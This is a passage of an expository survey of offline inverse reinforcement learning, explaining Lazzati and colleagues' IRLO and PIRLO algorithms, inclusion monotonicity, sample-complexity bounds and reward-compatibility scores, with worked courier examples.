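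The proof has to show that both sets are learnable and that no tighter approximation is learnable. IRLO estimates both sets from finitely many trajectories, which proves the first claim.

For tightness, consider any other rule that assigns a set of rewards $T(p)$ to each transition model $p$. Suppose this set is learnable and always lies inside the feasible set.

1. Take any model $p'$ in $[p]$. The behaviour policy produces the same distribution of trajectories under $p$ and $p'$, so an algorithm's output also has the same distribution under both.
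2. If $T(p)$ and $T(p')$ were different, no output could be arbitrarily close to both of them. This is the argument that ruled out learning the feasible set itself when $q$ could be 0 or 1. Since $T$ is learnable, $T(p) = T(p')$.
3. By assumption, $T(p')$ lies inside $\mathcal{R}_{p'}$, so $T(p)$ does too.
4. This holds for every $p'$ in $[p]$, so $T(p)$ lies inside the intersection of all these feasible sets, which is $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$.

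For the outer set, the same steps show that a learnable superset must contain every $\mathcal{R}_{p'}$ and therefore their union. The paper presents the proof as one by contradiction, which takes an extra reward in the supposedly better subset and finds a model in $[p]$ under which that reward is not feasible.

The theorem is about rules that work in every environment. A learner that always returns the feasible set for $q=0$ is correct when $q=0$, but when $q=1$ that set is neither a subset nor a superset of the true one.

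The theorem also assumes that the learner knows nothing about the transitions beyond what is in the data. Suppose the courier's employer knows from a map that the back road doesn't lead to the ring road. The best remaining destination is the village, where a delivery is worth 0.5, so the reward for useful deliveries now certainly fits, even with no recorded trips on the back road. The learner could use this kind of knowledge by taking the intersection and union over a smaller class of models.

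The tightest sets can be impractical to estimate because they depend on every triple the behaviour policy visits, however rarely. If the colleague takes the back road once in a thousand days, the learner needs thousands of days of data to estimate where it goes. Lazzati and colleagues therefore describe a variant that treats any triple visited with probability $\bar\rho$ or less as uncovered. The inner set can then only shrink and the outer set can only grow, but estimating them takes fewer trajectories. The threshold $\bar\rho$ must be low enough that the expert's actions still count as covered.

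### The same construction for experts who are optimal everywhere

Lazzati and colleagues also apply the construction to $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$, where it works much less well. That definition also depends on the expert's actions in states the expert never visits, so a reward in the inner set must be compatible with every model in $[p]$ and every possible choice of those actions. Such a reward must therefore make all actions optimal in every state the expert doesn't visit.

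The paper proves that, if the data miss at least one state at every stage, the inner set contains only "almost-constant" rewards. At each stage from 2 onwards, the expert's action earns the same amount in every state the expert visits, and the other actions in those states earn no more. In all other states, every action earns that same amount. The condition is easy to meet. At stage 1, for example, a fixed starting state is enough because the data then miss all the other states.

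With the coin-tossing colleague's log, the reward for useful deliveries is in the inner set for $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ but not for $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$. Formally, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$ also covers a courier who begins the day on the ring road, and every action has to be optimal for her. The log has no data on where her actions would lead, so they can all be optimal under every model only if all the places she might be at stage 2 have the same value. A delivery from the ring road would then have to be worth the same as one from the queue, which excludes the reward for useful deliveries.

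The outer set built from $\mathcal{R}_{\text{start}}$ is still useful to someone who wants the expert to be optimal everywhere, because it contains all of $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$. Any reward outside it is therefore wrong under both definitions. The inner set can contain rewards under which the expert would act badly in states it never visits, so a reward in the inner set may not belong to $\mathcal{R}_{\text{everywhere}}$.

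### Inclusion monotonicity

With a finite dataset, the learner only has estimates $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap}$ and $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup}$ of the two sets. These may be close to their targets and still be on the wrong side of the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask for a further property, *inclusion monotonicity*:

$$\Pr\left( \widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_p \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup} \right) \ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

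Suppose that in the two-action example the true $q$ is 0.5 and the behaviour policy sometimes plays $a_2$. For each $m$, consider the reward that gives $m$ for playing $a_1$ at the start, 1 for reaching $s_2$ and 0 otherwise. The expert earns $m$ and could have earned $q$ by playing $a_2$, so the reward is feasible if and only if $m \ge q$.

The dataset contains four tries of $a_2$, one of which reached $s_2$. A learner that estimates $q$ by the observed frequency, 0.25, will accept $m = 0.3$, but under that reward and the true $q$ the expert forgoes 0.2.

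A more careful learner could use a 95% confidence interval for $q$, which runs from about 0.006 to 0.806 for one success in four tries. It would put a reward in the inner set only if $m \ge 0.806$ and exclude it from the outer set only if $m < 0.006$. For these rewards, both inclusions hold whenever the interval contains the true $q$. With hundreds of tries, the interval would be much narrower, leaving far fewer rewards undecided. PIRLO applies this kind of pessimism to the whole transition model.

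The main benefit is that, with high probability, a reward from the estimated inner set makes the expert *exactly* optimal, however coarse the estimate is. After only four tries, a user who picks $m = 0.9$ already has a reward that fits perfectly. A PAC guarantee alone ensures only that each reward in the estimated set is close to one that fits, so the reward the user picks may make the expert slightly suboptimal. The outer set guards against wrongly excluding any reward that fits.

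Zhao and colleagues also use pessimism, but to bound reward values rather than to determine which rewards belong to the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues point out that this pessimism applies to the individual entries of a reward, so that the estimated reward is never higher than the true one for any state and action.

Inclusion monotonicity is worthless by itself, because a learner can achieve it without looking at the data. It only has to return the empty set as the inner estimate and the set of all rewards as the outer one. Returning the all-zero reward as the only member of the inner set would work as well. Lazzati and colleagues therefore always combine the property with a requirement on accuracy:

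$$\Pr\left( \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R}^{\cap},\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ \mathcal{H}(\mathcal{R}^{\cup},\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup}) \le \epsilon \right) \ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is again a Hausdorff distance. It compares the estimates with $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ and $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ rather than with the feasible set, because no amount of data from the same policies would close the remaining gap.

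## The algorithms IRLO and PIRLO and their guarantees

The Hausdorff distance between two sets of rewards depends on the distance used between individual rewards. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) define two such distances and give two algorithms. IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data) estimates the inner and outer sets to any desired accuracy. PIRLO, its pessimistic version, does the same and is inclusion monotonic, but its sample bound is much larger.

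### Distances that allow rewards of any size

In 2023, Metelli and colleagues measured the distance between two rewards as their largest difference at any state, action and stage, and only considered rewards between $-1$ and 1. Lazzati and colleagues allow rewards of any size, so with that distance the error would be infinite whenever the true and estimated sets differ at all. This is because multiplying a reward in the true inner set by 1,000 gives another reward in that set, which is 1,000 times as far from the nearest reward in the estimated set.

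They therefore divide by the size of the rewards. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value of any entry in $r$ or $\hat r$, and let $\Delta_h(s,a)$ be the absolute difference between the two rewards for action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. Let $\rho_h^b(s,a)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ at stage $h$, and let $\mathcal{Z}_h^b$ be the pairs for which this probability is positive. The two distances are

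$$d_\infty(r,\hat r) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h=1}^H \max_{s,a}\,\Delta_h(s,a),$$

$$d(r,\hat r) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h=1}^H\left(\sum_{s,a}\rho_h^b(s,a)\,\Delta_h(s,a) \;+\; \max_{(s,a)\notin\mathcal{Z}_h^b}\Delta_h(s,a)\right).$$

Both are 0 if $M=0$. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 now leaves the distance unchanged.

At each stage, $d_\infty$ is the largest difference over all pairs. For covered pairs, $d$ instead averages the differences, weighting each pair by how often the behaviour policy visits it. Suppose the estimated reward for useful deliveries is 0.6 instead of 0.5 for a village delivery and is correct everywhere else. Then $d_\infty$ is 0.1, whatever the data. If the courier's colleague takes the back road every other day, $d$ is $0.5\times0.1=0.05$. If he takes it once in a thousand days, $d$ is 0.0001. If he never takes it, the village delivery is uncovered and $d$ is 0.1 again.

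An error in a rarely visited triple therefore barely affects $d$, but it may still matter to someone who plans with the reward. Lazzati and colleagues show how large the discrepancy can be. If $\rho_b$ is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any triple it covers, then

$$d(r,\hat r)\ \le\ 2\,d_\infty(r,\hat r)\ \le\ \frac{2}{\rho_b}\,d(r,\hat r).$$

They also prove that a policy optimal under $\hat r$ loses at most $2M\,d_\infty(r,\hat r)$ in value under $r$, from any state and stage. If the village delivery is overvalued by 0.1, the courier could lose at most 0.2. A bound on $d$ gives the same kind of guarantee, but weaker by a factor of $1/\rho_b$.

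Because of the division by $M$, the results are *semimetrics*, which can violate the triangle inequality. For example, with one stage, one state and two actions, the reward $(2,0)$ is at a distance $d_\infty$ of 0.5 from both $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, but these are at a distance of 2 from each other. A relaxed form of the inequality still holds, which is enough for the learnability proofs.

The PAC requirement is that both estimated sets be within $\epsilon$ of their targets in Hausdorff distance, which can use either $d$ or $d_\infty$. The sample sizes to bound are the number of expert trajectories $\tau^E$ and the number of behaviour trajectories $\tau^b$.

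### IRLO estimates the problem and solves it as if the estimate were exact

Both algorithms assume that the environment is *tabular*, meaning that it has finitely many states and actions and that the learner estimates each triple separately. They also assume that the expert is deterministic and that the behaviour policy takes the expert's action with positive probability in every state the expert visits.

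IRLO has four steps:

1. It lists every state and stage that appears in the expert's trajectories, and records the action the expert took there.
2. It lists every triple of state, action and stage that appears in the behaviour trajectories.
3. For each of these triples, it estimates the transition probabilities by the observed frequencies: $\hat p_h(s'|s,a)$ is the share of visits to $(s,a)$ at stage $h$ after which $s'$ came next.
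4. It returns the inner and outer sets for the estimated problem, with $\hat p$ in place of $p$ and the observed triples in place of the covered ones.

A single dataset from the behaviour policy can replace separate expert and behaviour datasets if each step is also labelled with the expert's action. This can require slightly more trajectories, because the data must then contain every possible next state of each expert action at least once.

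IRLO can test whether a given reward belongs to the sets in the fourth step, but it cannot list all the rewards in them because there are infinitely many.

### Testing a reward by extended value iteration

Ordinary value iteration works backwards from the last stage, computing the value of each action from the values of the states it may lead to. *Extended value iteration* also chooses the best or worst transition model at each step. Lazzati and colleagues take the method from Auer, Jaksch and Ortner's *Near-optimal regret bounds for reinforcement learning* (2008).

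For a candidate reward $r$, the upper Q-values are

$$Q_h^+(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \begin{cases}\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}^+(s') & \text{if the data contain }(s,a,h),\\[2pt] \max_{s'}V_{h+1}^+(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

After the last stage, all values are 0. In a state that the expert visits, $V_h^+(s)$ is the upper Q-value of the expert's action, and in any other state it is the largest upper Q-value. The lower values $Q^-$ come from the same recursion with $\min_{s'}$ in place of $\max_{s'}$. The agent still chooses the best action in states the expert doesn't visit, because only the transition model is assumed to be unfavourable.

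$Q^+$ and $Q^-$ give the maximum and minimum in the membership conditions for the inner and outer sets, so testing membership only requires comparing them with the Q-value of the expert's action in every state the expert visits. In the table for the two-action example, the best and worst cases for $a_2$ under each of the five rewards are its $Q^+$ and $Q^-$ at the start.

The recursion goes through $H$ stages, $SA$ state-action pairs at each stage, and up to $S$ next states for each pair, so its running time is of order $HS^2A$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 stages, that is about 4,000 elementary steps for each of the two bounds.

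### How many trajectories IRLO needs

The theorems are easier to read with some abbreviations. Let $Z_b$ be the number of triples the behaviour policy covers, which is at most $SAH$, and let $S_b$ be the largest number of states it visits at any one stage. Like $\rho_b$, let $\rho_E$ be the smallest probability with which the expert visits any triple it covers. Finally, let

$$K = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+S_b\right).$$

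Theorem 5.1 states that IRLO meets the PAC requirement under $d$ with

$$\tau^b \le \widetilde{O}\left(H^3Z_bK+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}}\right), \qquad \tau^E \le \widetilde{O}\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_E}}\right),$$

where $\widetilde O$ hides constants and further logarithmic factors.

The expert sample size doesn't depend on $\epsilon$, because a deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state and stage, so one visit reveals it. The only risk is that the data never include some combination of state and stage that the expert visits. A triple of state, action and stage that the expert visits with probability $\rho_E$ is missing from all $\tau^E$ trajectories with probability $(1-\rho_E)^{\tau^E}$. If the expert visits 100 combinations of state and stage, each with probability at least 0.05, the formula in the proof gives 207 trajectories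 for $\delta=0.01$.

This assumption matters because real experts make mistakes. IRLO takes the expert's action at a state from any one trajectory that visits it. If the courier once takes the back road by mistake, IRLO could record that as her action at the depot, even if she takes the motorway on the other 206 trips.

The second term in the bound on $\tau^b$ has the same origin. It ensures that every triple the behaviour policy covers appears in its data at least once. For small $\rho_b$, it is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\rho_b$.

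The term $H^3Z_bK$ is the cost of estimating the transition probabilities. The proof obtains it as follows:

1. Take any reward $r$ in the true inner set. Construct a reward $\hat r$ that has the same Q-values under the estimated model as $r$ has under the true one. This means correcting each covered entry for the error in the expected value of the next state, and leaving the uncovered entries alone. Every comparison between the expert's action and an alternative then has the same result as before, so $\hat r$ is in the estimated inner set.
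2. No value exceeds $HM$ in size, so the correction at a triple is at most $HM$ times the error in its transition probabilities. After $n$ visits, that error is roughly $\sqrt{(\ln(1/\delta)+S_b)/n}$.
3. Average the corrections over the behaviour policy's visits and add up the stages. Rarely visited triples have larger errors, but also less weight in the average. Apart from the factors in $K$, the total is at most about $H\sqrt{HZ_b/\tau^b}$.
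4. Setting the total to $\epsilon$ and solving for $\tau^b$ gives $H^3Z_b/\epsilon^2$.

The same construction works in the other direction, from the estimated set to the true one, and for the outer set. In this construction, $r$ and $\hat r$ are equal on the uncovered triples, which is why $d$ can use a maximum over them.

$K$ contains $S_b$ for the same reason that the online lower bound contains $S$. The extra factor of $\ln(1/\delta)$ arises because the learner cannot choose how often to visit each triple, so some triples will by chance have fewer visits than expected. Lazzati and colleagues note that this factor always appears in ordinary offline RL too.

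If the only data come from the expert, $Z_b$ is at most $SH$ and the bound no longer depends on the number of actions. This makes the sets easier to estimate, but the gap between them is wider.

Theorem 5.2 gives the corresponding bound under $d_\infty$:

$$\tau^b \le \widetilde{O}\left(\frac{H^4K}{\rho_b}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}}\right),$$

with the same $\tau^E$. A rare triple now counts as much as any other, so the learner has to wait until it has seen even the rarest one often enough. The bound is never smaller than the one for $d$, apart from constants and logarithms. The visit probabilities at each stage add up to 1, so $1/\rho_b$ is at least the number of covered pairs at any stage, and $H/\rho_b$ is at least $Z_b$.

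### PIRLO allows for errors in the transition estimates

IRLO treats the observed frequencies as exact, so its inner set can contain rewards that don't fit. In the two-action example with $q=0.5$, the learner that saw $s_2$ once in four tries and accepted a reward with $m=0.3$ was in effect running IRLO.

PIRLO starts with the same estimates, but then considers every transition model that is reasonably close to them. This *confidence set* $\mathcal{C}$ contains the models $p'$ that satisfy two conditions. For every observed triple, the $\ell_1$ distance between $p'_h(\cdot|s,a)$ and $\hat p_h(\cdot|s,a)$, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states, must be at most

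$$b_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left[\ln\frac{4Z_b}{\delta}+(S_b-1)\ln\left(e\left(1+\frac{n}{S_b-1}\right)\right)\right]},$$

where $n$ is the number of visits to the triple and the data supply estimates of $Z_b$ and $S_b$. Also, the expert's own actions must not lead outside the states in which the data show the expert. If the behaviour data contain a next state for an expert action that the expert data happen to lack, PIRLO allows that state too. For unobserved triples, any transition probabilities are possible.

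PIRLO then shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap}=\bigcap_{p'\in\mathcal{C}}\mathcal{R}^{\cap}_{p'},\qquad \widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup}=\bigcup_{p'\in\mathcal{C}}\mathcal{R}^{\cup}_{p'}.$$

A reward stays in the inner set only if it would be there under every model in $\mathcal{C}$, and it leaves the outer set only if no model in $\mathcal{C}$ would keep it there. With high probability, the true model $p$ is in $\mathcal{C}$. In that case,

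$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal{R}_p^{\cap}\subseteq\mathcal{R}_p\subseteq\mathcal{R}_p^{\cup}\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^{\cup},$$

which is inclusion monotonicity.

The argument also requires the expert data to contain every state the expert visits. If a state is missing, PIRLO doesn't check the expert's action there, and its inner set may contain a reward under which that action is suboptimal. Widening the confidence set doesn't fix this, so PIRLO needs as many expert trajectories as IRLO.

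### Why the exact test is hard, and how to relax it

In IRLO's test, only the Q-values of the alternative actions vary across models, whereas in PIRLO's sets the expert's Q-value varies too. To decide whether a reward is in the inner set, the learner has to check whether there is a single model in $\mathcal{C}$ under which some alternative has a higher Q-value than the expert's action.

Extended value iteration cannot do this search. It relies on the best model for an action at one stage using the best values at the next, which the recursion has already computed. Here the search must make an alternative good and the expert's action bad, and these goals can conflict because both actions may lead through the same later state. The learner would therefore have to optimise transition probabilities at several stages together. Because values at one stage are transition probabilities multiplied by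 values at the next, and both factors are unknown, this is a bilinear program, which is hard to solve in general.

Lazzati and colleagues avoid it by letting the two sides of the comparison use different models. Let $Q_h^E(s;p')$ be the Q-value of the expert's action under model $p'$, and let $\bar Q_h(s,a;p'')$ be the value of the alternative $a$ under $p''$, followed by the expert's actions in the states it visits and by the best actions elsewhere. A reward is in the relaxed inner set if

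$$\min_{p'\in\mathcal{C}}Q_h^E(s;p')\ \ge\ \max_{p''\in\mathcal{C}}\bar Q_h(s,a;p'')$$

for every state the expert visits and every alternative. For the relaxed outer set, the minimum and maximum trade places:

$$\max_{p'\in\mathcal{C}}Q_h^E(s;p')\ \ge\ \min_{p''\in\mathcal{C}}\bar Q_h(s,a;p'').$$

The relaxed inner set lies inside $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^\cap$ because its condition is stricter than the exact one, and the relaxed outer set contains $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^\cup$ because its condition is more lenient. Both changes therefore preserve inclusion monotonicity.

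The relaxed test leaves some rewards undecided that the exact test could decide. Suppose both of the courier's roads lead to the same bridge, and the data only show that she gets across with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Getting across is worth 1, and taking the motorway adds 0.1. The motorway is better by 0.1 under every model, so the exact test accepts the reward. The relaxed test compares the motorway's worst case, $0.1+0.4=0.5$, with the back road's best case, 0.6, and leaves the reward out of the inner set. The reward is still in the outer set, so PIRLO treats it as undecided.

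Extended value iteration can compute each side of the relaxed test, because each is a separate maximum or minimum. To find the best case for an observed triple, it sorts the next states by value and moves up to $b/2$ of the probability from the worst states to the best one. For the worst case, it does the reverse. Sorting adds a factor of $\log S$, so the running time is of order $HS^2A\log S$.

The reward for useful deliveries illustrates this on the courier's data. Suppose the coin-tossing colleague's log covers 400 days, 200 on each road, and the motorway led to the ring road on exactly 80% of its days. The colleague covers five triples and reaches three states at stage 2, so for $\delta=0.05$ the radius $b$ is about 0.415, and up to 0.2075 of the probability can move.

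- In the motorway's worst case, the courier reaches the ring road with a probability of only $0.8-0.2075$, so the motorway is worth about 0.59.
- In the back road's best case, it leads to the ring road with probability 0.2075 and to the village otherwise, so it is worth $0.2075\times1+0.7925\times0.5$, or about 0.60.

The worst case is just below the best case, so the reward is not yet in PIRLO's inner set. After 500 days with the same frequencies, the worst case is 0.61 and the best case is 0.59, so the reward is in the set. IRLO would have accepted the reward throughout, because it only compares 0.8 with 0.5.

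The radius is wide because it has to be valid for all triples and all patterns of next states at once. In the two-action example, with four covered triples and the same $\delta$, four tries of $a_2$ give a radius of about 2.05. The $\ell_1$ distance between two probability distributions is at most 2, so PIRLO treats $a_2$ as if the data contained no information about it.

### What inclusion monotonicity adds to the bound

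PIRLO's bounds also involve $\rho_{b,E}$, the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy visits any triple that the expert visits. This probability is positive because the behaviour policy covers the expert's actions, and it is at least $\rho_b$.

Theorem 6.1 states that PIRLO is inclusion monotonic and meets the PAC requirement under $d$ with

$$\tau^b\le\widetilde O\left(H^3Z_bK+\frac{H^6K}{\rho_{b,E}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}}\right).$$

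Theorem 6.2 is the version for $d_\infty$:

$$\tau^b\le\widetilde O\left(\frac{H^4K}{\rho_b}+\frac{H^6K}{\rho_{b,E}}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\rho_b}}\right).$$

Both need the same number of expert trajectories as IRLO. The difference from IRLO is the term $H^6K/\rho_{b,E}$, which comes from uncertainty about the expert's route. When an alternative action leads back to that route, PIRLO uses the route's highest plausible value for the alternative and its lowest plausible value for the expert.

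Each remaining stage can add up to $4HM$ times the radius $b$ to the gap between these two values, so over $H$ stages the gap can reach $4H^2Mb$. The rewards must compensate for a gap of this size at every stage, so the total error in the set is of order $H^3b$. Since $b$ shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the number of trajectories needed scales with $(H^3)^2 = H^6$.

The term depends on the least visited triple on the expert's route even under $d$, where an average was enough for IRLO. An action missing from the data might lead directly to the least visited state on that route, so the proof has to allow for the largest $b$ on the route. This also means PIRLO's constructed rewards, unlike IRLO's, can differ from the originals at uncovered triples.

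### The bounds with numbers

Take $S=10$, $A=4$, $H=10$, $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$. The distances add up the errors of all ten stages, so $\epsilon=1$ under $d_\infty$ allows an average error of 0.1 per stage, relative to the largest reward. Suppose the behaviour policy covers all 400 triples, visits those on the expert's route with probability at least 0.05 and visits the rarest triple with probability 0.01. Then $K$ is about 67. The table shows the terms that depend on $\epsilon$, omitting constants and hidden logarithms.

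| Theorem | Algorithm | Distance | Terms that depend on $\epsilon$ | Behaviour trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | IRLO | $d$ | $H^3Z_bK$ | 27 million |
| 5.2 | IRLO | $d_\infty$ | $H^4K/\rho_b$ | 67 million |
| 6.1 | PIRLO | $d$ | $H^3Z_bK+H^6K/\rho_{b,E}$ | 1.37 billion |
| 6.2 | PIRLO | $d_\infty$ | $H^4K/\rho_b+H^6K/\rho_{b,E}$ | 1.41 billion |

The remaining term, which ensures that every covered triple appears in the data, is only about 460 trajectories.

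These numbers are useful for comparing terms, but not for planning how much data to collect. Including the constants and logarithms from the proof of Theorem 5.1 raises the 27 million in the first row to about 16 billion. This is also a worst-case bound, and a particular reward may need far less data. In the courier's case, 500 days were enough.

In this example, requiring inclusion monotonicity under $d$ adds a factor of about 50. This factor depends heavily on the horizon, since halving $H$ divides the extra term by 64. It also depends on how often the behaviour policy visits each triple. If the policy visited every triple on the expert's route twice as often, the extra term would halve.

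Under $d_\infty$, the rarest triple can largely determine the bound for IRLO. If its probability were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the bound would rise from 67 million to 670 million. The variant that treats triples with probability below a threshold $\bar\rho$ as uncovered avoids this increase, because its bound depends on $\bar\rho$ instead of $\rho_b$.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bounds for the exact sets $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^\cap$ and $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}^\cup$ as for PIRLO, so the relaxation is not what makes PIRLO's bounds large. They also prove a tighter bound for the exact outer set alone. They give no lower bounds for the offline problem, so it remains open whether every inclusion monotonic algorithm needs a number of trajectories that grows with $H^6$.

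## Grading rewards by how suboptimal they make the expert

The bounds for IRLO and PIRLO grow with the number of states, so neither algorithm suits a car or a helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. Ordinary RL handles such environments by assuming a simple structure. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) showed that the usual structure does not make the feasible set easier to learn, and proposed scoring each reward instead. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati and colleagues, 2025) extended the score to fixed datasets. The bibliography page *Filippo Lazzati* lists that paper only as a preprint.

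The feasible set is again the one for an expert who is optimal from the start. All rewards lie between $-1$ and 1.

### Why learning the feasible set takes data from every state

The usual structure is a *linear MDP*. A known function $\phi$ describes each state-action pair by $d$ numbers, called features, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

$$r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle,\qquad p_h(s'|s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,$$

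where $\theta_h$ and $\mu_h$ are unknown. A learner can then draw conclusions about a state it has never seen from other states with similar features. In ordinary RL, this makes it possible for the sample size to depend on $d$ instead of the number of states $S$.

Theorem 3.1 in *Reward Compatibility* states that this does not work for the feasible set. For any PAC algorithm, there is a linear MDP in which it needs at least $S$ samples of the expert's actions, even if it can ask for the expert's action in any state it likes. The proof uses a one-step environment:

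- An episode can start in any of $S$ states and ends after one action.
- There is a single feature, which is 1 for action $a_1$ and 0 for action $a_2$. A linear reward is therefore a single number $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, which $a_1$ earns in every state, while $a_2$ earns 0.
- Expert 0 always plays $a_1$. For each $i$ from 1 to $S$, expert $i$ plays $a_2$ in state $s_i$ and $a_1$ everywhere else.

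Expert 0 is optimal whenever $\theta\ge0$. Expert $i$ is optimal only if $\theta=0$, because playing $a_1$ in most states requires $\theta\ge0$ and playing $a_2$ in $s_i$ requires $\theta\le0$. The Hausdorff distance between the two feasible sets, measured by the largest difference between rewards, is 1, so no estimate can be closer than $1/2$ to both.

If a learner has queried fewer than $S$ states and the answer was always $a_1$, at least one state $s_j$ remains unqueried. The learner therefore cannot distinguish expert 0 from expert $j$, and whichever set it returns is wrong for one of them.

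Choosing the states at random hardly helps. With $m$ queries, there is a state $s_j$ that the learner fails to query with probability at least $1-m/S$. A learner that is right about expert 0 with probability at least $1-\delta$ will be wrong about expert $j$ with probability at least $1-m/S-\delta$. This lower bound must be at most $\delta$, so $m\ge(1-2\delta)S$. With a million states and $\delta=0.01$, the learner needs at least 980,000 queries. If $\delta$ is below $1/(2S)$, it must query all $S$ states.

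The difficulty arises because linearity restricts the reward and the transitions but not the expert's policy. If the learner knows that policy in every state, an algorithm in Lazzati and colleagues' 2024 paper learns the feasible set in a number of exploration episodes that doesn't depend on $S$. Weaker assumptions about the environment don't help, because the impossibility result applies to any class of environments that includes the linear ones.

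Even a perfectly learned feasible set can be useless in a linear MDP. For example, expert $i$'s set contains only the reward that is 0 everywhere. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this happens whenever, at every stage, no hyperplane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the actions it doesn't choose. For expert $i$, a single exception in a million states is enough to cause this.

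### The score

That exception costs expert $i$ very little. If $\theta=1$ and all million starting states are equally likely, playing $a_2$ in $s_i$ lowers the expert's return by one millionth. The feasible set excludes the reward anyway. The *non-compatibility* of a reward measures this loss instead:

$$\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)=J^*(p,r)-J(\pi^E;p,r).$$

It is the return that the expert forgoes under $r$. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards with a score of 0.

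Lazzati and colleagues illustrate the score with an expert who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and eats the muffin. None of these three rewards is feasible:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $r_1'$ | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Under $r_1$ the muffin is almost the best choice, while under $r_2$ it is worthless. Neither reward is in the feasible set, but their scores differ.

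The third reward has the same score as the first, although an agent that optimised it would eat the soup instead of the cake. The expert's choice of the muffin doesn't show how the soup and the cake compare. A low score therefore means only that the expert did nearly as well as possible under that reward. It doesn't identify the true reward any better than membership in the feasible set does.

The score also depends on the scale of the reward, so rewards should be put on a common scale before their scores are compared. Multiplying $r_2$ by 0.01 lowers its score from 1 to 0.01, the same as for $r_1$, without changing how it ranks choices. One alternative is the ratio $J(\pi^E;p,r)/J^*(p,r)$, which is 0.99 for $r_1$ and 0 for $r_2$ at any scale. But the ratio requires non-negative rewards, and it changes when a constant is added to the reward. For example, adding 1 to every entry of $r_2$ raises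 the ratio from 0 to 0.5. Lazzati and colleagues prefer the difference because it is easier to analyse and most RL theory measures suboptimality this way.

In the one-step environment, the score removes the need to visit every state. Let $w_i$ be the probability of starting in $s_i$. The scores for expert 0 and expert $i$ differ by $w_i|\theta|$. If $s_i$ is a rare starting state, missing the exception barely changes the score, and if it is common, the expert's trajectories will show the exception. The learner only has to estimate how often the expert plays $a_1$. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 trajectories are enough to estimate every score to within 0.05 with probability 0.99, regardless of the number of states.

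### Inverse reinforcement learning as classification

Since no algorithm can list a whole feasible set, Lazzati and colleagues recast IRL as a *classification problem*. Given a reward $r$ and a threshold $\Delta\ge0$, the algorithm should accept $r$ if $\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)\le\Delta$ and reject it otherwise. The rewards it should accept form the set $\mathcal{R}_\Delta$, which is the feasible set when $\Delta=0$ and grows as $\Delta$ increases.

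The algorithm has only an estimate $\widehat{\mathcal{C}}(r)$ of the score. The PAC requirement is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true score for every reward the user might propose. Let $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_\eta$ be the set of rewards whose estimated score is at most $\eta$.

- If $\widehat{\mathcal{C}}(r)\le\Delta-\epsilon$, the true score is at most $\epsilon$ higher, so it is at most $\Delta$.
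- If $\overline{\mathcal{C}}(r)\le\Delta$, the estimate is at most $\epsilon$ higher, so it is at most $\Delta+\epsilon$.

Together these give

$$\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{\Delta-\epsilon}\subseteq\mathcal{R}_\Delta\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{\Delta+\epsilon}.$$

Applying the same argument again shows that the inner estimate is not too small and the outer one not too large:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\Delta-2\epsilon}\subseteq\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{\Delta-\epsilon},\qquad \widehat{\mathcal{R}}_{\Delta+\epsilon}\subseteq\mathcal{R}_{\Delta+2\epsilon}.$$

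Suppose $\Delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.02$. A user who wants no false acceptances accepts only rewards whose estimated score is at most 0.03. Every accepted reward has a true score of at most 0.05, and every reward with a true score of at most 0.01 is accepted. A user who wants no false rejections raises the threshold to 0.07, and may accept rewards with true scores of up to 0.09.

This works less well for $\Delta=0$. If the user accepts rewards whose estimate is at most $\epsilon$, they get the whole feasible set, along with other rewards whose true score may be as high as $2\epsilon$. To accept only feasible rewards, they would have to require an estimate of at most $-\epsilon$, and almost no estimate is that low. So the score provides no equivalent of PIRLO's inner set, whose rewards make the expert exactly optimal with high probability.

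### CATY-IRL, the online algorithm

CATY-IRL (Compatibility for IRL) has a batch of expert trajectories and can also explore the environment. It works in two phases:

1. It explores using an existing algorithm for *reward-free exploration*, which collects enough data to plan for any reward that someone might specify later. This phase doesn't use the expert's trajectories.
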